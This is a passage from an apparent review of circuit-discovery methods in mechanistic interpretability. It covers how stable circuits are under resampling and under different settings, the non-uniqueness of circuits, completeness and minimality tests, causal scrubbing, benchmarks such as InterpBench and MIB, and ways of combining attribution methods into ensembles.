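The five-component network can illustrate all three causes of low overlap. Noising and denoising have different targets, so noising finds A and B while denoising finds C and D. If the measured effects also contained random errors, this noise would make weak components cross the cut-off only some of the time. The smallest set that keeps the output at 3 is not unique, so a search for it can return either A, B and C or A, B and D.

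Rerunning a single method helps to tell these explanations apart.

| Explanation | New prompts of the same kind | New seed or search order, same prompts | New threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different targets | Each method returns much the same map | Much the same map | Maps grow or shrink, but the methods still disagree about the same components |
| Noise | The map changes, but less so with more prompts | Little change, unless the method itself is random | Weak components come and go, while strong ones stay |
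| Non-uniqueness | The map may change even with many prompts | The map may change and work equally well | The search may switch to another working map |

More than one explanation can apply at once. A method that always searches in the same order can also hide other maps that work equally well. If ACDC always tests C before D, it removes C and keeps D every time, so its map looks stable even though one with C instead of D would work as well.

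### Variation from resampling the prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much EAP-IG circuits change with the data. They used IOI, subject-verb agreement and year completion in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. They resampled each dataset 100 times by drawing prompts at random with replacement, reran the whole search on each resampled version, and compared the edges of the resulting circuits. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. The circuit error in the table is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

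| Change to the data | Average Jaccard overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same prompts | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New dataset | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

At an overlap of 0.561, resampling alone changes more than a quarter of a typical circuit's edges. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to rewording than individual edges are to sampling. But a reworded dataset also brings new sampling noise, so that does not explain why rewording changed the circuits less than resampling did. The paraphrase average also leaves out subject-verb agreement, so the rows do not cover the same tasks.

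To find where the variation starts, they patched every edge exactly for IOI in GPT-2 small. An edge's effect typically had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. With edge attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Averaging over n independent prompts divides this relative spread by √n. With 100 prompts, the error in an average score would therefore be about 5% for exact patching and at least 10% for many edges scored with edge attribution patching. Errors this large matter little for a strong edge but can reorder edges with scores near the cut-off.

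A small change in score can then add or remove an edge by moving it across the cut-off. *Certified Circuits* (2026) avoids this by leaving borderline components undecided. Across 40 random seeds and 100 classes of ImageNet photographs, its circuits had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.973. Because the method is stable by design, this result shows how much a different selection rule can reduce instability, but not whether the rule finds the right components.

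A better gradient estimate also helps. EAP-IG multiplies a component's average gradient over the steps from the corrupted to the clean input by the total change in its activity. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, instead multiply each gradient by the change in activity during that step:

Σ_k ∂M(x_k)/∂a · (a_{k+1} − a_k),

where M is the output measure, x_k is the input at step k and a_k is the component's activity on that input. Suppose an activity rises from 0 to 1 in the first of two steps and then stays there, while the gradient is 1 in the first step and 3 in the second. EAP-IG gives a score of 2, although the activity did not change while the gradient was 3. The new method, called CEAP, gives 1.

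Wu and colleagues compared circuits from four separate sets of 1,000 prompts. CEAP's circuits overlapped with each other about as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more, with similar faithfulness. Some of EAP-IG's instability therefore comes from the estimator, not the network.

Other variation is real and would remain with more prompts, because the model uses different edges for different sentence templates. Wu and colleagues identified a circuit separately for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within a group but hardly at all between groups. Averaging scores over a whole dataset may hide this difference, which could be one reason paraphrasing changed the circuits so little in the resampling study.

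### Variation from the settings

Changing a method's settings can alter its circuits more than changing the prompts does. Méloux and colleagues ran seven configurations of edge attribution patching and its variants on the instruction-tuned Llama model. On year completion, six of the seven circuits had nearly the same error, 0.19 or 0.20, but their overlap with the most typical circuit ranged from 0.086 to 1. We would expect this if different circuits can explain the same behavior equally well. Overlap was also low on IOI, but that is not evidence of several good explanations, because those circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and their outputs failed to match the full model's on at least 69% of prompts.

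The preprint *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied seven choices together for IOI in GPT-2 small, including the search objective, the replacement value, the corrupted prompt and the faithfulness metric. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the selection rule. The median pair of circuits had a Jaccard overlap of 4%.

Circuit size partly explains the low overlap. A third of the circuits had only 10 edges and others had up to 10,000, and a 10-edge circuit cannot have an overlap above 0.001 with a 10,000-edge one. Mahale therefore compared circuits of equal size by whether most of their components lay in early, middle or late layers. Pairs disagreed 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits, so the searches found real structure, but not enough to determine even this rough location.

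Sampling noise contributed little to the differences between circuits. Mahale turned each circuit into a short description of its main layers and its size, and 73.2% of pairs had different descriptions. Holding the seed fixed, which selected the prompts in this study, lowered the figure by only 0.1 percentage points. Holding the faithfulness metric fixed lowered it to 59.4%.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

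In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested directly for non-uniqueness in networks small enough to check every candidate circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 gave the right answer on all test inputs. They then found an average of 536 consistent ways to interpret the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates.

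They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two different algorithms for XOR. For each algorithm, they searched for groups of neurons that behaved like its intermediate steps when the neurons' activities were swapped between inputs. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. The tests therefore did not show where the computation happens or which algorithm the network uses.

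As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on more logic functions at once reduced the number of interpretations, up to about four functions, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

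These counts do not measure overlap. One valid circuit can consist of another plus some harmless neurons, so many of the 85 circuits may differ only slightly.

Further interventions can rule out some candidates. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a blog post about another toy network, compares several circuits that all scored perfectly when the author patched the circuit itself, in either direction. When the author patched everything outside the circuit, the scores differed and one set of nodes scored highest, though versions of this set with different edges still tied. The second experiment complemented the first by eliminating candidates rather than adding components.

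### Several circuits for one task in GPT-2

Checking every circuit is impossible in a language model, but researchers can search for alternatives. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, trained edge masks to find one circuit in GPT-2, then trained new masks with a penalty for reusing its edges:

L_overlap = (1/|E|) Σ_{e∈R} p_e,

where E is the set of all edges, R is the set of edges in the earlier circuit, and p_e is a number between 0 and 1 that rises as the new search favours keeping edge e. They tested each circuit by setting the signals on all other edges to zero.

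For IOI, Chen, Jin and colleagues found one circuit with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every test prompt, yet they shared only 96 edges, a Jaccard overlap of 4.1%. The researchers describe this overlap as close to chance. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 of the model's 32,491 edges, so 96 is about twice the chance level, but still small. On eight other benchmarks, the pairs of circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%, with accuracies above 91%.

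They then ran the IOI search 20 times. The circuits shared 20 edges without the penalty and 11 with it, out of more than 900 in an average circuit. The researchers take this as evidence against a common core. However, 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly share no edges, and the 11 shared edges alone gave an accuracy above 90%. The result is therefore strong evidence against a unique circuit but weaker evidence against a common core.

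The smallest working circuit had three edges, running from the input to the first MLP, then to the values of attention head L10H7, and then to the output. It chose the right name 86.7% of the time. Without these edges, the search found no good circuit for IOI as a whole, but it did find one when the researchers treated the two orders of the names as separate tasks.

L10H7 is a negative name mover, so it lowers the right answer's score in the intact model. In the three-edge circuit, its attention cannot depend on the prompt's names, because the edges into its queries and keys are cut. It may lower the repeated name's score more than the other name's just because the repeated name appears twice. If so, the circuit gets the right answer through a mechanism that the intact model does not use.

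Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that the alternative circuits they found differ from backup heads because they are already active when the model runs normally. But their test sets signals from the rest of the network to zero, which could itself activate backup heads. The test measures what each circuit can do alone, not how much the intact model relies on it.

Other search methods also gave more than one answer:

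- With ACDC, they kept the threshold fixed and changed only the order in which the search visited the heads within each layer. The circuits had 353 edges on average, and 174 were common to all runs.
- With edge attribution patching, changing only the names in the IOI prompts changed the circuit.
- With Edge Pruning, they changed the random seed. The two least similar IOI circuits had an overlap of 0.34 when the search had to match the model's full output distribution, but only 0.064 when it had to predict just the right answer.

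The Edge Pruning result suggests that a stricter definition of the behaviour leaves fewer circuits that satisfy it.

### Different circuits can perform the same computation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* responds to such findings by suggesting that circuits with different edges may still express one mechanism. The paper uses a copying task in which a model sees a random sequence, some unrelated tokens and the start of the sequence again, and has to predict the next token. There were five conditions, four using tokens from different frequency bands, from rare to common, and one using a mixture. Running ACDC on three separate samples for each condition in five Pythia models gave 75 circuits.

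The circuits looked specialised. In every model, circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, by 0.013 to 0.032. But in tests of what the circuits did, this difference had almost no consequence:

- A circuit from one sample performed as well on another sample from the same band, with accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017.
- Adding edges found in only one band to the edges common to all five conditions raised accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on the edges' own band.
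- In all models except the smallest, edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that separated the common core from the full circuits.

Equal accuracy can come from different computations, so the researchers also swapped internal activity between bands and found it interchangeable. As a further check, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. Ablations had already shown that the two rules relied on different components, and the same tests detected the difference. The tests can therefore find separate mechanisms, at least in small networks. The researchers did not look for specialisation at particular token positions or in features within a component.

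Mahale found the opposite in the IOI circuits, where circuits with different edges also behaved differently. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.015 for their behaviour. The two results are compatible because the 75 copying circuits came from one method with fixed settings for each model, whereas Mahale varied the replacement value, the corrupted prompt and the metric, all of which change what a search measures. Non-uniqueness can explain the variation among the copying circuits, but the IOI circuits probably also differed because the searches measured different things.

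### A test for complementary methods

Disagreement between two methods is informative only if it exceeds each method's disagreement with itself. Let r_AA be the correlation between method A's scores on two separate samples of prompts, r_BB the same for method B, and r_AB the correlation between A's scores on one sample and B's on another. If both methods estimate the same quantity with independent errors, then approximately

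r_AB = √(r_AA · r_BB).

Suppose the two methods' scores have a correlation of 0.4. If each method has a correlation of only 0.5 with its own rerun, noise would limit the correlation to about 0.5 even if both methods measured the same thing, so noise explains most of the disagreement. If each has a correlation of 0.95 with its own rerun, noise can't explain the gap. The same reasoning applies to sets of components, although there is no exact formula. To show a difference beyond noise, the overlap between methods should be clearly lower than the overlap between reruns of each method.

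The copying circuits from *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* show why the baseline matters. The table shows how much ACDC's circuits overlap with those ACDC finds on a new sample, and how much they overlap with EAP-IG circuits of the same size.

| Model | ACDC with ACDC | ACDC with EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.60 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.42 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.32 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.36 |
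| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.28 |

In the largest model, ACDC and EAP-IG circuits overlap by 0.28, but two runs of ACDC overlap by only 0.385, so the difference between methods is smaller than the 0.28 alone suggests. In every model, the two methods still overlap less than two ACDC runs do. This does not make them complementary, because in the four larger models the EAP-IG circuits were correct on only 2% to 15% of prompts, compared with 88% to 96% for ACDC. A full test would also need the overlap between repeated runs of EAP-IG.

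Non-uniqueness can still explain disagreement between methods that exceeds the baseline. Suppose one search always tests C before D and another always tests D before C. Each returns the same map every time, yet the two maps differ. To show that the methods have different targets, the researcher should also predict the pattern of disagreement from how the methods work and check that it appears. If the two searches swapped their testing order, C and D would trade places in their maps, whereas a noising sweep would miss both in any order.

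Two earlier results meet this standard better. Haklay and colleagues found that letting scores cancel across token positions changed the top-ranked edges far more than using different data did, and the cancellation explains which edges should move in the ranking. Noising and denoising also disagree predictably on IOI. Noising understates the importance of heads that others can replace, including some backup heads, while denoising misses heads that act through others.

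### Stating what a map leaves open

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, a 2026 position paper, argues that researchers should state this uncertainty in their claims. A claim should name the estimand (the quantity a method targets), the intervention class (the changes to the network that the claim relies on) and the equivalence class (the explanations that are equally consistent with the evidence).

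The paper gives the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. They look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Similarly, a second method is valuable if it can separate explanations that the first could not.

One objection is that an explanation need not be unique if it helps predict or control a model. The position paper replies that we still need causal claims to tell when that success should carry over to new conditions. Two circuits that work equally well on the tested prompts may fail on different untested prompts.

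For the five-component network, a claim in this form would specify the estimand as the output when a chosen set of components keeps its clean activities, and the interventions as replacing the activities of all other components with their values from one corrupted prompt. Two smallest sets preserve the output of 3: {A, B, C} and {A, B, D}. These interventions give no reason to prefer either set, so the evidence does not support singling out A, B and C as the circuit.

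## How can a dependency map be checked?

In the five-component network, the sets {A, B, C} and {A, B, D} are both perfectly faithful, but each leaves out a component that can keep the network working. Faithfulness shows that a circuit can produce the behaviour on its own. Researchers need other checks to find out whether the circuit contains everything the network relies on, whether every component in it is needed, and whether it predicts anything new.

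### Completeness and minimality

*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) lists faithfulness, completeness and minimality as criteria for judging a circuit. Wang and colleagues defined them for the IOI circuit. Let M be the set of all components, S the circuit, and F(X) the average output when the researcher ablates every component outside X. The symbol ∖ means "without".

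- A circuit is faithful if |F(M) − F(S)| is small.
- It is complete if |F(M∖K) − F(S∖K)| is small for every subset K of the circuit. The model and the circuit must respond alike to the same damage.
- It is minimal if every component v in the circuit matters in some situation. That is, for some set K of other circuit components, |F(S∖K) − F(S∖(K ∪ {v}))| is large.

C and D, which back each other up, show why faithfulness is not enough. The table uses noising as the ablation.

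| Circuit S | Removed set K | Output of the model without K | Output of the circuit without K | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | None | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| A, B, C | C | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| A, B, C, D | C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| A, B, C, D | C and D | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The circuit {A, B, C} is faithful but incomplete, because when C is removed, the full model can still use D and the circuit can't. Adding D makes the circuit complete. The larger circuit is also minimal, even though removing C or D alone changes nothing, because removing either one has an effect once the other is gone.

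The IOI circuit has too many subsets to test every one, so Wang and colleagues sampled them. Random subsets and whole groups of heads produced only small gaps. But when they built a subset one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. The *Practical Review* describes completeness as a test with random ablations, and the IOI circuit would have passed that test.

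Wang and colleagues also tried a smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers. Its output differed from the full model's by only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the larger circuit, so choosing by faithfulness alone would have favoured it. But random and group removals easily showed that it was incomplete, which made it the worse explanation.

### Statistical tests and random circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned similar criteria into three strict statistical tests:

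- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outscore each other.
- Independence: after the circuit's removal, the remaining network's scores should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality: removing any edge should change the score more than removing an irrelevant edge usually does. To obtain irrelevant edges, the researchers add random paths to the circuit.

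The tests were applied to six published circuits. Two came from transformers compiled with Tracr. Another, the docstring circuit, predicts the next variable name in the description of a Python function.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
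| Year completion | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Passing an equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no clear violation. A test with too few prompts could miss one, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

The IOI and year-completion circuits both failed Shi and colleagues' minimality test. They could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges, and about half of the year-completion circuit's, with little loss of faithfulness. But their test removes each edge from an otherwise intact circuit, so it treats a backup's edges as unnecessary. The circuit {A, B, C, D} would fail this test even though it is minimal by Wang and colleagues' definition. Some of the removable IOI edges may therefore belong to backup heads.

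Two milder tests compare a circuit with random ones. The IOI and year-completion circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Larger random circuits make this comparison harder to pass because they may contain the whole circuit under test. If the behaviour depends on exactly that circuit, random circuits should match its faithfulness about as often as they contain all of it.

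The other test compares the damage from removing each circuit with that from removing a random set of edges of the same size. All four circuits from trained models passed when the random edges came from outside the circuit, but the docstring circuit failed when they came from the whole model. Matching only size is a weak control if the circuit differs from random edges in other ways. Li and Subramani therefore also matched the type of component, and Gong and colleagues matched depth and damage to the task.

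### Causal scrubbing

These tests only check which components belong in a circuit. Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced in 2022, tests claims about what information the components carry. Suppose the hypothesis is that a head in the IOI circuit encodes only the position of the repeated name. The head's activity on any other sentence with the repeated name in that position should then be an equally good substitute. Components that are irrelevant under the hypothesis can take their activity from any sentence. The researcher makes all the replacements that the hypothesis permits and checks whether the behaviour persists.

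Redwood Research used causal scrubbing to refine accounts of induction in a small language model and of a model that checks whether parentheses balance. In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) tested the method on artificial graphs whose true structure they knew. It could identify true hypotheses and measure how wrong a false one was, but they also found limitations.

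Two other tests can check the same kind of hypothesis. In an interchange test, the researcher writes the hypothesis as a small program and runs it on one input, but gives one variable the value it has on a second input. The researcher then does the same with the matching component in the network and compares the two outputs. A local test checks each step separately by comparing the value the program calculates from a component's inputs with the value the component represents. Each of the three tests accepts some hypotheses that another rejects.

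| Explanation | Causal scrubbing | Interchange test | Local test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every component carries the whole input, and all of it matters | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| The network uses one mechanism, when it really averages two identical copies | Fail | Fail | Often passes |
| The explanation includes an invented step that never affects the output | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The first explanation passes causal scrubbing because it permits no replacements. It fails the interchange test because it implies that swapping one component will produce the other input's answer, which doesn't happen. The second can pass the local test because each step in the chosen copy is correct, but tests that intervene on the network reveal the missing copy. Tests that compare only outputs can't detect the invented step. Passing several tests is therefore stronger evidence than passing one.

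### Networks with a known circuit

Researchers can also test the mapping methods on networks whose circuits they already know. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes how to compile a program into a transformer. Operations on single positions become MLPs, and operations that move information between positions become attention heads. Each variable in the program gets its own dimensions of the residual stream.

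Compiled transformers look very different from trained ones because most of their weights and activations are zero and they have no normalisation layers. For *InterpBench* (2024), Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to contain known circuits. Of the 86 models, 85 are based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified IOI circuit.

The training procedure swapped activations between two inputs in both the known circuit and the new network, and penalised any difference in their outputs. A network could pass this test and still use components outside the intended circuit, so the procedure also swapped the activations of those components and penalised any resulting error.

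On 16 of these models, ACDC recovered the circuits significantly better than edge attribution patching and two methods that train masks, but not significantly better than EAP-IG. Edge attribution patching may have done worse partly because the way the models were made gave them unusually small gradients.

The circuits in these models also depend on the value that replaces an ablated activation. Under mean ablation, only components in the circuit affected the output, but under zero ablation other components did too. The training allows a component outside the circuit to contribute the same amount on every input, and mean ablation preserves this contribution while zero ablation removes it.

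Compiled programs are a poor test of how well a method handles interactions. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured the interaction between each component and its bypass, defined as the gap between the component's noising and denoising effects, in all 129 Tracr programs in the *InterpBench* repository. In 99 programs, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was still zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output. An interaction can arise only if an operation combines the patched variable with something else that differs between the inputs, for example by comparing two counts. A method can therefore score perfectly on most of these programs without being able to handle backups or AND structures. The measurements cover only the compiled programs, and the networks trained to imitate them may have larger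 interactions.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods mainly on ordinary trained models: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. A fifth model contains a known IOI circuit. The benchmark has public leaderboards that score submissions on private test data, and a separate track for methods that locate a particular concept inside a model.

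It defines faithfulness as a ratio. If m is the logit difference and ∅ is the model with every component ablated, then

f(S) = [m(S) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)].

This ratio exceeds 1 when a circuit outscores the full model, which can happen if the circuit omits components that oppose the right answer. Suppose the helpful components raise the logit difference from 0 to 4 and the negative name movers lower it to 3. A circuit with only the helpful components then scores 4/3, or about 1.33. This is a good result if a researcher is looking for the components that support the answer, but an error if the goal is to describe everything the model does.

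The benchmark therefore has two scores, both calculated over circuits S_k that contain a proportion k of the edges:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(S_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(S_k)| dk

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that perform better, while the circuit-model distance (CMD) measures any departure from the full model, so a CMD of 0 is best. The researchers estimate both from ten circuit sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the edges. Circuits with less than 1% of the edges cover only a hundredth of the range, so neither score is very sensitive to how well a method finds tiny circuits.

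The table shows CMD on IOI for two models, and the ROC-AUC for recovering the known circuit's edges. "Contrasting prompt" and "mean" refer to the replacement values used in the search.

| Method | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 | ROC-AUC, known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Edge attribution patching, contrasting prompt | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
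| Edge attribution patching, mean | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blended activities | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Trained masks | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.74 |

Attribution and mask training located circuits best overall, and EAP-IG on blended inputs had the best average score. Exact patching did best on GPT-2 small but poorly on Qwen-2.5 and on the known circuit. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few prompts for exact patching because it is slow. They also point out that exact patching measures edges one at a time, while the score depends on ablating many together.

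### Predicting new interventions

The benchmark scores every circuit by patching in activations from contrasting prompts, which favours methods that search with the same replacement. Edge attribution patching with contrasting prompts matched or beat the version that uses mean activations in all 11 combinations of model and task. On the known circuit, where the score involves no ablation, the version with mean activations did slightly better. This last result comes from only one model, but it shows that the choice of scoring intervention can affect which method appears best.

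Scoring a map with the same intervention that produced it is circular. If a search keeps whichever edges preserve the output under one kind of ablation, high faithfulness under that ablation shows only that the search succeeded, not that the map describes how the network works. Testing on new prompts guards against overfitting to the original ones, but the test is still circular if it uses the same ablation.

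The strictest available check is to predict the results of interventions that weren't used to build the map. This requires a rule for combining the components' effects, as well as a list of the components. The table compares two sets of noising predictions for the five-component network. One comes from adding up the single effects, and the other from treating A and B as an AND and C and D as an OR.

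| Components noised | Drop predicted by adding | Drop predicted by AND and OR | Actual drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C and D | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both rules fit the single interventions perfectly, and only the joint interventions show that the additive rule is wrong. A failed prediction can therefore mean that the map has the right components but the wrong rule for combining them. A successful prediction supports the map only for the kinds of intervention tested, so the most informative interventions are those for which rival maps predict different results.

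Measurements from Vaidvanathan and colleagues allow such a test on the IOI task. The separate drops in logit difference from ablating the circuit's 26 heads and the other 118 add up to a predicted drop of 6.19 for ablating all 144, but the measured drop was 3.68. Completeness tests similarly check whether a circuit predicts how the full model responds to joint removals. Khemais also predicted the effects of joint edits in small transformers and found that the predictions became less reliable as interactions grew.

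A map can also predict behaviour on new kinds of prompt. Because the IOI circuit relies on detecting which name repeats, Wang and colleagues expected the model to make more errors when both names repeat. They inserted a sentence that repeated the right answer, such as "Mary had a good day", before the clause that the model has to complete. The model then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated the wrong name instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the increase. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit.

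Testing a circuit on new kinds of prompts is less informative if the circuit already fails on the kind used to find it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used edge attribution patching to find a GPT-2 circuit on IOI sentences with two people. The circuit's faithfulness was only 0.07 on two-person sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people, so its poor transfer is weak evidence about whether the model uses different mechanisms for the two.

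## How can several methods be combined into one map?

Researchers combine methods in three main ways. They merge the scores that different methods give to the same component or edge, use one method to choose what another will test, or apply several interventions to each component and keep the results separate. Merging is suitable when the methods estimate the same quantity but make different errors. When they measure different things, as noising and denoising do, a merged score loses the information about where they disagree.

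### Merging scores

In the five-component network with output Y = A·B + (C + D − C·D) + E, noising finds A and B, while denoising finds C and D. The table shows three common ways to merge the sizes of the noising and denoising effects.

| Component | Noising | Denoising | Average | Maximum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
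| D | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The union of the two maps contains every component whose maximum score is above 0, and the intersection contains those whose minimum score is above 0. The intersection is empty. The union and the average both include A, B, C and D, but neither distinguishes the AND from the OR. Including E would require adding a third method, zero ablation.

Keeping only the components found by both noising and denoising removes real components whose effect depends strongly on the state of the others. Intersection is a reasonable way to remove false positives from repeated estimates of one quantity, but noising and denoising measure different quantities.

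The scores also need a common scale. An effect measured in logit difference and a trained mask value between 0 and 1 have different units, so the method with the larger numbers would dominate a plain average. Converting both to ranks avoids this but discards the sizes of the effects.

### Ensembles in the 2025 BlackboxNLP shared task

The best evidence on combining methods comes from a competition that used the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task well, while the circuit-model distance (CMD) is lowest for circuits that behave like the full model.

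Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, tried three ensembles:

- The parallel ensemble averages each edge's scores from edge attribution patching and two versions of EAP-IG. All three approximate exact patching, so the researchers treated their scores as comparable. A plain average worked better than a weighted average, the maximum or the minimum.
- The sequential ensemble uses EAP-IG scores as the starting point for Edge Pruning. It ranks the edges in each layer by absolute score, converts the ranks into starting probabilities of keeping each edge, and trains the masks for 1,000 steps. Masks have no sign, so the researchers recover one from the original scores or from the gradient with respect to the mask.
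- The hybrid ensemble averages the three gradient scores with those from the sequential ensemble.

The table shows results on the competition's private test data.

| Method | CPR, IOI, GPT-2 small | CPR, IOI, Qwen-2.5 | CPR, multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Average CPR | Average CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG alone | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 | 1.59 | 0.03 |
| Parallel | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 | 1.59 | 0.04 |
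| Sequential | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 | 1.75 | 0.04 |
| Hybrid | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 1.83 | 0.03 |

Averaging the gradient methods improved results on IOI but worsened them on the multiple-choice questions. On those questions, Arad and colleagues list scores of 0.85 and 0.77 for the two methods averaged with EAP-IG, so the result ended up close to the weaker methods. Including a weak method doesn't always hurt, though. On IOI in Qwen-2.5, the average beat all three of its component methods, even though edge attribution patching scored only 0.26 by itself.

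The hybrid ensemble raised the average CPR by 15% but left the average CMD unchanged, so it got better at finding components that support the answer but no better at describing the whole model. This may be partly because Mondorf and colleagues chose their settings to minimise CMD − CPR, and CPR varies over a much wider range. All the members replaced activities with those from contrasting prompts, so none of the ensembles could detect a contribution like E's.

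In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) merged scores from repeated runs of one method, EAP-IG, on ten resampled versions of the data. The scores changed sign between samples for 9.1% of edges on IOI in GPT-2 small and 6.5% on the multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5. The researchers discarded edges whose sign was uncertain.

On validation data, this filter raised CPR in all six combinations of model and task but worsened CMD in four of them. For IOI in Qwen-2.5, CMD rose from 0.025 to 0.285. Some edges with an unstable sign must therefore affect the model's behaviour, perhaps because they help on some prompts and hurt on others.

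Nikankin and colleagues also replaced the usual greedy construction of a circuit with integer linear programming, which searches for the connected set of edges with the highest total score. Total scores rose significantly, but faithfulness hardly improved. They suggest that this gap arises because attribution scores differ from the edges' true importance. Interactions between edges could also explain it, because a sum of separate scores can't represent edges that work only together or that replace each other.

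### Running methods in sequence

Starting with a fast method saves computation, but the later methods never test the components it rejects. In the five-component network, gradients from the clean run give C, D and E a score of 0. Exact noising would then confirm A and B, and the researcher would have no sign that anything was missing. Adding gradients from the corrupted run takes one more backward pass and keeps C and D as well.

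*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rai and Ganguly, 2026) applies ablation and then patching to a transformer from particle physics. The network classifies jets, which are sprays of particles from collisions, by whether they came from a top quark or from lighter quarks and gluons. Rai and Ganguly zero-ablated each of the network's 16 attention heads in five separately trained copies and kept the six heads with the largest effects. They then patched these six in one copy and sorted them into two sources, three relays and a readout.

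They never patched the other ten heads, although six of them also had significant ablation effects. The pipeline therefore could not have found a head with a small ablation effect and a large patching effect. Their chart shows a patching effect of zero for these ten heads by convention.

The patching results are also hard to interpret because the clean and corrupted runs barely differed. To corrupt a jet, Rai and Ganguly replaced its particles with those of another jet, drawn from a sample that was half top quarks. The average logit difference was 0.021 in the clean runs and 0.089 in the corrupted ones. They scored each head by the fraction of this gap that its clean activity restored:

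(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

The denominator is −0.068, so small changes produce large scores. The main source head, L0H1, scored +4.25. If the score is a ratio of these averages, the patch lowered the logit difference by only about 0.29, while zero-ablating the same head lowered it by 1.49 on top-quark jets. The relay heads had negative scores, meaning that their patches raised the logit difference and made the jet look more like a top quark. Rai and Ganguly interpret these scores as signs that the relays depend on the source head. The signs stayed the same when they swapped whole jets, but the denominator was then even closer to zero. Pairing each top-quark jet with a background jet would give a clearer contrast.

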